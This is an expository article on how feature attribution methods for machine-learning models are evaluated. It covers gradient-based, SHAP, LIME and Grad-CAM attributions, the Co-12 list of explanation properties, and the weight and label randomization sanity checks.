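# Sanity Checks for Feature Attribution Methods and the Co-12 Properties

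## What feature attribution is and why it needs checking

Feature attribution techniques explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. They give each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word, or a table column, a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. Developers use these numbers to look for faults in a model, and a doctor may use them to decide whether to believe the model's diagnosis.

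In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a classifier that labels photographs as wolves or huskies. The classifier is the predictor, the trained model whose outputs need explaining. To explain a prediction, the researchers divided the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and computed a weight for each patch, positive if the patch pushed the classifier towards the animal it predicted. Their procedure is an attribution method. The weights for one photograph, arranged according to the positions of their patches, form an attribution map. People usually view it as a heatmap, and image researchers also call it a saliency map.

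Let $f(x)$ be the score that the predictor gives to one class for the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. An attribution method takes $f$ and $x$ and returns one number per feature, $R_1, \dots, R_d$.

### The main methods

Most attribution methods for neural networks start from the gradient, $R_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. Multiplying by the feature's own value gives input times gradient, $R_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. These two methods can rank features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a saver whose capital after ten years is $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds more capital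 in the second investment. But if the saver put in 100,000 and 1,000 dollars, input times gradient gives 105,000 and 10,000, so the first investment accounts for most of the capital. Both rankings are right, because the gradient measures the effect of an extra dollar and input times gradient measures how much each investment contributed to the total.

The gradient also fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the score climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and $x$ gets no credit at all. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a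 baseline $x'$ (for images, typically a black picture) to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, so the score for $x$ is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full increase in $f$. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness.

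Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) make $n$ copies of the image, add random noise to each, and average their maps $M$, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k)$. They saw little further change in the average beyond 50 copies.

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes how the gradient passes back through each ReLU in the network. It keeps a gradient value only if the value is positive and the unit was active for this input. All other values become zero, which removes evidence against the class.

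Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns a picture into a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where some pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each grid in the last convolutional layer to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then computes the map as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. For the networks described in the paper, this map has 14 by 14 cells and is enlarged to the size of the picture. Multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map gives a sharper map, called Guided Grad-CAM.

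Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the output score and splits it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, keeping the total constant down to the pixels. In one common rule unit $i$ with activation $a_i$ receives

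$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j ,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection to unit $j$, $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that on networks with only ReLU units this rule gives the same scores as input times gradient, as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible. So agreement between those two methods is no independent confirmation of either.

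SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, borrows from game theory. Let $v(T)$ be the prediction when only the features in the set $T$ are present and reference values stand in for the rest. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is what adding it contributes, averaged over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

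Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. Computing the sum exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls generally infeasible above about 20 features. In practice, SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of feature sets.

LIME, the method from the wolf experiment, greys out random selections of patches, runs the predictor $f$ on each altered picture, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results, giving more weight to pictures close to the original $x$. It chooses $g$ to minimise $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of $g$ near $x$, $\pi_x$ measures nearness to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. When $g$ is linear, as it usually is, its coefficients are the scores.

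### Why the right scores are usually unknown

Infinitely many attributions can fit the same prediction because, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, there are $d$ unknown scores and only one known output. Further requirements narrow the choice but do not settle it. For example, when $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is all zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ and the Shapley value gives half to each feature, yet both satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, write that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

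An attribution depends on the baseline as well as the method. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ with a baseline of (1, 0), because only $x_2$ differs from that baseline. Attributions can differ far more in real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

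People can't supply the missing answers either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. Researchers can avoid this problem by building models whose reasoning they know in advance, but people want explanations for models whose reasoning is unknown.

### A bad explanation or a bad model

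When there is no known correct attribution to compare against, the obvious check is to look at the attribution map and judge whether it makes sense. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three relied only on this kind of anecdotal evidence.

The wolf classifier shows why this is not enough. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made it bad by picking 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had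 labelled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

This is a small but real success for attribution. But the students trusted the maps without checking them, and the maps happened to be right. Ribeiro and colleagues knew the classifier used snow because they had planted that cue. Without that knowledge, a heatmap that highlights the snow could mean either that the classifier uses the snow, or that it uses the animal and the attribution method is wrong. The opposite error is probably worse, since a method that highlighted the animal's face whatever the classifier did would have looked more sensible here and hidden the classifier's reliance on snow.

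Correctness, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the predictor does, while plausibility is how convincing people find it. Nauta and colleagues separate the two in the Co-12, their list of twelve explanation properties, where plausibility is called coherence. Judging maps by eye measures plausibility. Ancona and colleagues expect this to do harm, because it favours methods whose maps match the viewer's expectations over methods that may follow the network more closely. For example, Smilkov and colleagues developed a technique that removes the speckle from gradient maps, but they acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision.

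Measuring whether explanations help people also fails to show whether they reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to accept the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning. They worry about a judge who reads a convincing but false explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

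### Maps that need no model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, extended the argument against judging maps by eye. They compared the maps that several attribution methods produced for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply. An edge detector uses no predictor and no training data, yet on their three photographs its output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The edge detector's output even seemed to show what mattered for the class, since the outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird".

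Simple arithmetic explains part of the resemblance. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network with a single 3 by 3 filter followed by ReLU units and a sum, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. The same units are active everywhere across an even patch of sky, so the gradient there is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. This happens even if the filter has learned nothing. Smilkov and colleagues note that methods that multiply by the input can also pick up edges from the photograph itself, because a sharp black-and-white boundary can show up in the product even if the gradient has no boundary there.

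None of this proves that the method is faulty, because a classifier may really depend on outlines, and a correct map would then look like a line drawing. But a good-looking map is little evidence that the method works when a tool with no access to the model can produce one too. To find out whether a map depends on the model, researchers have to change the model and check whether the map changes too, which is the idea behind the randomization tests that Adebayo and colleagues then ran.

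### The logic of a sanity check

A sanity check does not require the right scores. It requires only a property P that the right scores must have, whatever they are. The argument then runs:

1. If the method is correct, its maps have property P.
2. Its maps lack P.
3. Therefore the method is not correct.

A correct attribution method for a trained classifier must produce a different map when random numbers replace the model's learned weights. An edge detector's output stays the same, so we can rule it out as a correct method without knowing what the correct map is.

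Passing a check does not show that a method is correct. A program that printed fresh random numbers every time would pass any check that only requires the scores to change. Bach and colleagues give a more realistic example. Suppose two features contribute +3 and −1 to a score of 2, and a method divides the 2 in proportion to the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs. It reports 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to the output, so the method passes the completeness check, but it credits the second feature with raising the score when that feature lowered it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that one counterexample is enough to disprove a method, whereas proving it correct might require checking the entire input space.

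A failure can also be disputed, usually at step 1. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on every input receive identical attributions. That seems right if an attribution divides credit for the output. But someone who wants to know how a network computes its output can reply that two networks may compute the same output in different ways, and that a correct explanation should show the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg object instead to the all-or-nothing verdict in step 3. They argue that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails, and that a degree of faithfulness would be more useful to know. Adebayo and colleagues make the verdict depend on what the map is for. They say a map that ignores the learned weights is useless for debugging them but might still carry information about the network's architecture.

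### Measuring whether two maps differ

Step 2 needs a number, because maps seldom stay exactly the same or change completely. The commonest is the Spearman rank correlation. It replaces the scores in each map by their ranks and correlates the ranks. With $n$ features, no ties, and $\delta_i$ the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

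The value is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders.

The value of $\rho$ can depend heavily on whether one takes absolute values first. For the maps (4, 2, −1, −3) and (−4, −2, 1, 3), which differ only in sign, $\rho$ is −1 on the signed scores but 1 on the absolute values, which are identical. Neither choice is right for all images. Smilkov and colleagues observe that the sign of the gradient carries meaning in images of handwritten digits, where the strokes are always white. In ordinary photographs, a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background give opposite signs for the same evidence, and absolute values make clearer pictures. Adebayo and colleagues reported both versions, and for some methods the two disagreed about whether the map had changed.

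Rank correlation ignores where the pixels are. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two maps window by window. For windows $p$ and $q$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{pq}$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(p,q) = \frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q + c_1)(2\sigma_{pq} + c_2)}{(\mu_p^2+\mu_q^2+c_1)(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2+c_2)} ,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The index for the whole map is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1. Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide and kept the signs. Signed scores sit awkwardly in this formula, which suits brightness values that are never negative. If every score in a window flips its sign, both brackets in the numerator can turn negative, and their product comes out positive again, so SSIM can rate a complete reversal as close agreement. With absolute values it always does.

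To find out what counts as a low score, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 50 photographs with random noise. For the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, SSIM and both versions of the Spearman correlation averaged within 0.001 of zero. But when two input-times-gradient maps come from the same photograph, the correlation of their absolute values can stay well above zero even if the gradients have nothing in common, because both maps contain the photograph as a factor.

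## The twelve Co-12 properties and the checks listed under each

An attribution map that changes when the model changes meets one requirement of a good explanation, but it might still be too cluttered to read or be the same for every class. Nauta and colleagues gathered such requirements from the literature on explanation quality and merged those that overlapped, which left twelve properties. They then sorted the tests that researchers run on explanation methods by the property each test measures.

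### The papers behind the review

To find those tests, they searched the titles of papers published at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explain", "explanation" and "interpretable". The search returned 606 papers. They removed workshop papers, tutorials and anything that did not introduce, apply or evaluate a way of explaining a machine-learning model, which left 361. Of these, 312 introduced a new method, and the percentages below refer to those 312.

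Of the papers, 33% relied on anecdotal evidence alone. Another 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% a user study, with some including both. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, so about one paper in twenty tested its explanations on the kind of people who might use them.

Most of the quantitative evaluations covered only one or two of the twelve properties. In 73 papers they covered exactly one, often coherence (whether an explanation matches people's expectations). Coherence and output-completeness (whether an explanation is enough to account for the model's output) were evaluated most often, ahead of correctness (whether an explanation matches the model).

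These figures cover the field up to 2020, when the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence was already falling. They may also undercount evaluation, because Nauta and colleagues did not read the papers' appendices. Searching by title also misses many papers. Neither *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* nor *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* has any of the search words in its title, although the review does describe the tests from the first.

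### What the properties mean

Six of the properties concern the content of an explanation. The first is *correctness*, which means faithfulness to the predictor. It does not depend on whether the prediction is right, since a correct explanation of a bad classifier shows the classifier's bad reasoning.

*Completeness* is how much of the predictor's behaviour the explanation covers, and it has two parts. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the predictor's internal working the explanation describes. A printout of every parameter and calculation would describe all of it, while an attribution map describes very little, because it gives one number per feature and leaves out how the network combined the features. Output-completeness is whether the explanation is enough to account for the output. Nauta and colleagues use two example maps to contrast this with correctness. A map that highlights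 one relevant pixel may be correct but probably does not account for the whole output, while a map that highlights the entire image does account for it but probably has wrong scores. Integrated Gradients satisfies a different property, also called completeness, which concerns only the sum of the scores.

*Consistency* means that identical inputs get identical explanations. Methods that rely on random sampling, such as LIME, can fail this because two runs on the same input may produce different explanations. The property also includes implementation invariance, a requirement from Sundararajan and colleagues that models with identical outputs for every input get identical explanations.

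*Continuity* means that a small change to the input that barely affects the predictor's response should also barely affect the explanation. *Contrastivity* is how well the explanation separates one outcome from another, so a map for "wolf" should differ from a map for "husky". *Covariate complexity* is how hard it is to understand the features in the explanation and their interactions. A single pixel means little to a person, and one number from a word's internal representation means even less, but an image patch that shows a beak is easy to interpret.

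Three properties concern presentation. *Compactness* is the size of the explanation, which matters because people can take in only so much at once. *Composition* is its format and organisation, for example whether a set of rules appears as a table or a tree. *Confidence* is whether the explanation includes information about uncertainty in the prediction or in the explanation itself, and whether that information is accurate.

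The last three concern the user. *Context* is how relevant the explanation is to the user's needs and expertise. *Coherence* is how plausible the explanation is to people. *Controllability* is how far the user can interact with the explanation or correct it.

### The checks for attribution maps

Nauta and colleagues found 29 kinds of check that need no human participants. For 22 of them, feature scores or heatmaps were among the main types of explanation that researchers had tested. The table lists each of those 22 under the property it mainly measures.

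| Property | Check | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Model parameter randomization | Randomizes the predictor's weights and expects a different map |
| | Explanation randomization | Scrambles an explanation built into the predictor, such as attention weights, and expects a different output |
| | White-box check | Explains a model with readable reasoning and compares the two |
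| | Controlled synthetic data | Explains a model trained on data with a planted cue |
| | Single deletion | Removes one feature and compares the change in output with its score |
| | Incremental deletion or addition | Removes or adds features in order of their scores |
| Completeness | Preservation | Keeps only the highlighted features and expects the same prediction |
| | Deletion | Removes all the highlighted features and expects a different prediction |
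| | Fidelity | Compares the predictor's output with the output that the explanation implies |
| | Predictive performance | Compares the explanation's own predictions with the true labels |
| Consistency | Implementation invariance | Compares maps from two models that give the same output |
| Continuity | Stability for slight variations | Alters the input slightly and expects a similar map |
| Contrastivity | Target sensitivity | Asks about another class and expects a different map |
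| | Data randomization | Trains a model on shuffled labels and expects a different map |
| Covariate complexity | Covariate homogeneity | Checks whether a feature always stands for the same human concept |
| | Covariate regularity | Measures how noisy the scores are |
| Compactness | Size | Counts the features in the explanation |
| | Redundancy | Measures the overlap between its parts |
| Composition | None for attribution | |
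| Confidence | Confidence accuracy | Compares stated uncertainty with measured error |
| Context | Simulated user study | Tests on artificial data whether the explanation would help with a user's task |
| Coherence | Alignment with domain knowledge | Compares the map with human annotations |
| | Agreement between methods | Compares the map with maps from other attribution methods |
| Controllability | None for attribution | |

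Researchers have used some of these checks far more than others. Nauta and colleagues cite about 60 papers that compared explanations with domain knowledge, but only five that randomized a model's parameters and three that randomized its labels. They conclude that quantitative checks exist for all twelve properties. *BEExAI* (2024), which describes a benchmark for tabular data, argues instead that some properties still lack a well-defined quantitative evaluation. That seems fair for attribution maps, since two rows of the table are empty and only two papers in the review measured the accuracy of confidence information.

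In the table, Nauta and colleagues separate the two tests from Adebayo and colleagues, putting parameter randomization under correctness and label randomization, which they call data randomization, under contrastivity. They reason that shuffling the labels changes the target function that the model learns, so the explanation should change too. This stretches the meaning of contrastivity, because label randomization compares two models on the same input, whereas target sensitivity compares two classes within one model.

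A method can do well on one contrastivity check and badly on another. Eigen-CAM, one of two attribution methods in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026), uses the strongest pattern in the network's last block of convolutional layers as its map. Its map for an image is the same whatever class the user asks about, so it has no target sensitivity. But training on shuffled labels would probably change the pattern, and Eigen-CAM would then pass the label randomization test. A contrastivity result therefore means little without the name of the check. Failing label randomization also counts against correctness, because a map that stays the same when the model is trained on shuffled labels cannot reflect what the model learned from the labels.

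Nauta and colleagues object to papers that present fidelity as a measure of correctness, because fidelity compares only outputs, and an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs by quite different reasoning. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that, for any classifier, one can construct another with the same outputs on all the data but arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps.

Under Co-12, agreement between attribution methods counts only as coherence. Two methods may agree because they share a flaw, or because they are the same calculation, as LRP and input times gradient can be.

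Some checks measure more than one property. In incremental deletion, a steep early drop in the output is evidence of correctness. If removing all the highlighted features changes the decision, the explanation is output-complete. The number of features removed before the decision changes measures compactness.

### Trade-offs without pass marks

Nauta and colleagues set no passing scores for Co-12 properties such as correctness and compactness, and no weights for combining the twelve. They would like the field to agree on minimum standards eventually, as it has for predictive models, but they propose none. They recommend choosing several checks that together cover as many properties as possible.

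"From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods" says it may be unreasonable to expect one method to do well on every property. Completeness conflicts with compactness, since every added detail makes the explanation longer. Coherence can conflict with correctness, as with the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. A correct map highlights the snow, so it scores badly on coherence when the tester compares it with an outline of the animal.

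One way to handle such conflicts, which they take from Herman, is to get the content right first, especially correctness and completeness, and only then simplify the explanation for its audience. But they accept any trade-off that the developer justifies well. To make the trade-offs visible, they suggest a radar chart with one axis per property, or a set of labels like those on consumer goods.

This tolerance makes sense for most of the list, since a developer can reasonably give up some detail to get a map that people can read. The tolerance makes much less sense for a sanity check, because compactness cannot make up for a map that does not depend on the model's weights. Nauta and colleagues describe sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so trade-offs should be considered only among methods that meet this condition. The list does not separate requirements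 from matters of degree, so its users have to decide which checks are which.

### What the software covers

The choice of checks depends partly on which ones are already available in software. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) examined 17 toolkits with 86 evaluation metrics between them and assigned each metric to the Co-12 properties. The broadest toolkit, Quantus (version 0.3.1), covered six of the twelve: correctness, completeness, continuity, contrastivity, compactness and coherence. Eight toolkits covered only one property.

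No toolkit had a metric for covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context or controllability. Le and colleagues think some of these, such as context and controllability, suit user studies better than automatic benchmarks. Only one small toolkit covered consistency, which is more surprising because running a method twice and comparing the maps takes no human judgement.

Quantus included the parameter randomization test, but none of the 17 toolkits included the label randomization test. This is probably because the label test requires a second model trained from scratch on shuffled labels, whereas a toolkit can quickly randomize the weights of a finished model.

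A metric's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Le and colleagues classify Quantus's Consistency metric under continuity, and they also found toolkits using different names for the same metric. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025), a survey of the field, criticizes the lack of standard definitions, even for completeness and faithfulness, and proposes a rival hierarchy of formally defined properties.

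Different implementations of the same metric can give very different numbers. Le and colleagues explained the classification of one handwritten digit with three attribution methods, then computed infidelity for each map with the metric's original code and three toolkits, all at default settings. Infidelity measures the gap between the output change predicted from the attribution scores and the actual change when the input is altered, so lower is better.

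| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

GradientShap is a sampling method related to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. All four programs put the three methods in the same order, which is reassuring, although one digit is very little evidence. The distances between the methods differ, however. GradientShap is close to the plain gradient in Captum but close to Integrated Gradients in the other three programs. Le and colleagues trace the discrepancies to the toolkits' different defaults for altering the input, and advise against comparing values across toolkits. These discrepancies would also make pass marks hard to set, because a limit of 100 would accept every map in the first two rows and reject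 every map in the last two, although the maps are the same.

### How later researchers cut and extended the list

Researchers who adopt Co-12 rarely use all of it. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023), by two of its creators, applies it most fully. The paper covers classifiers that learn typical parts of objects, such as a car tyre, and classify a picture by the parts they detect in it. It keeps all twelve properties but treats several as met by design. Such a model's decision process is also its explanation, so it is correct, output-complete and contrastive without any test. The main correctness check left is on the step that turns a learned part into an image patch for people to look at. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) builds on this work with a software library and further metrics.

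When a property is "met by design", the guarantee covers the model but not whether people can understand its explanations. Nauta and Seifert cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people tried to predict a model's output from an explanation. When the model had classified the picture correctly, participants guessed its answer 43% of the time from the explanations of one part-prototype model and 48% of the time from Grad-CAM heatmaps. The part-prototype explanations were complete by design but apparently no easier to follow than the heatmaps.

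Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, cut the list to seven for ProtoScore, their benchmark for models that explain a prediction by pointing to a typical example. They had three kinds of reason for dropping the other five:

- Completeness is met by design, and composition does not vary between the methods they compare.
- Controllability does not apply, because users cannot interact with current models of this type.
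- Context and coherence need human participants.

They then added two criteria of their own, which assess whether the examples represent all the groups in the training data and how cleanly the model's internal representation separates those groups.

ProtoScore averages the nine scores with equal weight, so the total can hide large differences between them. On a dataset of heartbeat recordings, one model scored a perfect 1.00 for correctness but 0 for representing the training data, and its total was 0.59. Another model had a higher total, 0.65, although it scored only 0.69 for correctness. The correctness score is also open to question. Monke and colleagues compute it by checking whether the model gives the same prediction for an input and for its typical example. This measures a form of fidelity, which Nauta and colleagues warn against treating as correctness. Monke and colleagues defend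 the choice by saying that their models reason through the examples anyway, but that defence would not apply to attribution maps.

In *EXCODER*, a study of feature attribution on time series, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) chose their checks before their properties. They convert a recording into a short sequence of codes, each standing for 25 time steps, and attribute the prediction to the codes. Many standard checks assume continuous inputs, so they picked three they could adapt: incremental deletion, implementation invariance and agreement between methods. They give no property-by-property reasons for leaving out the rest.

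According to Hahn and colleagues, the three checks cover correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. The claim about continuity is doubtful because none of the checks compares the map of an input with the map of a slightly altered copy, which continuity requires. They do compare maps across models trained from different random seeds, but that tests consistency.

They also introduce a new metric, which counts how often training examples that share the stretch of codes a method rates most important also belong to the same class. They describe it as a measure of correctness and consistency, but it is closer to coherence because it compares the explanation with the labels in the data and not with the model's behaviour. If a model relies on a misleading pattern, an accurate map of what it relies on would score badly, just as a map that correctly highlights the snow scores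 badly against an outline of the wolf.

Arrighi and colleagues tested five properties: correctness, coherence, continuity, contrastivity and compactness, which they call complexity. They wanted to know whether supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent images of the same class similarly and images of different classes differently, gives image classifiers better attribution maps. They set the other seven properties aside because these concern presentation or need information that their data and models lack. That reason fits composition and context well but completeness less well, since they were already running a deletion test and could use its curve to check whether an explanation is output-complete.

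They also object to consistency, which would require them to compare explanations from different models trained on the same data. Such models often rely on different features while performing equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. If two models use different features, correct maps of them should differ, and a method that gave both the same map would be consistent but wrong. Nauta and colleagues mention a narrower version of the requirement, from Atanasova and colleagues, that avoids this problem by applying only to models that follow the same reasoning path. But to apply it, a tester would already have to know the reasoning path, which the explanation is supposed to reveal.

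The remaining properties also conflicted with each other. On a set of photographs from 50 classes, contrastive training improved the deletion score of Grad-CAM maps from 0.17 to 0.10, where lower is better. Arrighi and colleagues measured both continuity and contrastivity with SSIM, the similarity index for pairs of maps. Similarity between the maps of a photograph and a noisy copy rose from 0.38 to 0.61, which improved continuity, but similarity between the maps for two different classes also rose, from 0.20 to 0.34, which worsened contrastivity. Anything that makes a method's maps more alike in general will have this effect. Reporting either score alone would be misleading, since a method that always produced the same map would get a perfect score for continuity.

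None of these last three studies tested context or controllability. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026), which kept four properties for explanations of a model's uncertainty, didn't test them either. Papers that report an evaluation based on Co-12 have usually measured only the properties that a computer can measure.

Another reason for dropping properties is the claim that they depend only on the attribution method. *How to Probe* (2025), a study of how training affects heatmaps, makes this claim about consistency, completeness, coherence and continuity, which should then stay the same when the model changes. But Arrighi and colleagues used Grad-CAM throughout and changed only the training, and the continuity scores improved. The new training objective may not explain all of the improvement, since they also trained the contrastive models on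 more heavily altered images, including blurred ones. Either way, the predictor changed the score, so a continuity result for an attribution method may not hold on another model.

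## Randomizing the model's weights and its training labels

Nauta and colleagues put the two tests from Adebayo and colleagues under different properties, but both tests work the same way. The tester applies an attribution method to a properly trained model, then repeats this with the same input on a copy that lacks something the original learned. In the weight test, which the Co-12 review calls model parameter randomization, the copy has random numbers in place of learned weights. In the label test, the copy was trained on the same images with shuffled labels. If the two attribution maps are nearly the same, they do not depend on what the copy lacks.

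### The models and the measures

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on networks of very different sizes. One was Inception v3, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They used a public copy that has the right class among its top five guesses 93.9% of the time. They also tested a small convolutional network and a plain fully connected network. They trained these two on MNIST, which has small pictures of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which has pictures of clothes in the same format. Both small networks classified about 99% of the test digits correctly.

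They compared maps by Spearman rank correlation, using both signed and absolute values. On ImageNet, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM) and compared outlines by correlating the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which record how strongly the values change in each direction within each cell of 16 by 16 pixels.

### Randomizing the weights

In cascading randomization, the tester replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and computes a new map. The tester then repeats this for each layer below in turn, leaving the layers above it random, until no learned parameters remain. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps, one for each block of layers. Each step also reset the block's biases and the variables that normalize its activations. The random numbers came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

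If randomizing the output layer already destroys the map, the later steps of the cascade give little evidence about whether the map also depends on the lower layers. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomized one layer at a time, keeping every other layer at its trained weights.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed during the cascade, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Randomizing a single layer gave matching results, and those two methods' maps barely changed whichever layer was randomized.

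In one example of the failure, Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on an Inception v4 model trained to estimate a child's age in months from a bone X-ray. They computed one map before randomizing all the model's weights and one after, and the two were virtually indistinguishable. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it moves backward through the network, which removes most of the influence of the later layers.

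The result for Guided Grad-CAM is less certain. Its map is the product of the guided backpropagation map and the Grad-CAM map, so it should change when the Grad-CAM map does. A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures in the submitted draft looked identical to the guided backpropagation pictures, even in a corner where Grad-CAM scored zero. If the final experiments contained the same error, only guided backpropagation has been shown to fail.

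Grad-CAM passed, but that result depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, the SSIM between its original and randomized maps was about as high as for the two methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, so its maps are almost flat within the 5-pixel windows that SSIM compares.

Integrated Gradients and input times gradient looked much worse when the comparison ignored the signs of the attributions. In their maps of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still recognizable after several blocks of randomization. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, as did SSIM and the outline measure. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, and on Inception v3 its curve coincided with the gradient's. By that measure, these methods pass as clearly as the gradient does.

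### A linear example

A model with two features shows how the signs can matter this much. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with the input $x = (1, 3)$, a baseline of zero and learned weights $w = (2, -1)$. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, so its average along the line from the baseline to the input is also $w$. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $R_i = x_i w_i$, the same as input times gradient, and the scores are (2, −3). Suppose randomization then replaces the weights with (−1, 2).

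| Method | Learned weights | Random weights | Ranking with signs | Ranking by absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | Reverses | Reverses |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, −3) | (−1, 6) | Reverses | Unchanged |

With absolute values, Integrated Gradients ranks the second feature highest both times because that feature's value is three times as large. This usually happens with other random weights too. If both weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the second feature has the larger absolute score about 80% of the time under Integrated Gradients and 50% of the time under the gradient. If the scores keep their signs, each feature ranks highest half the time under either method.

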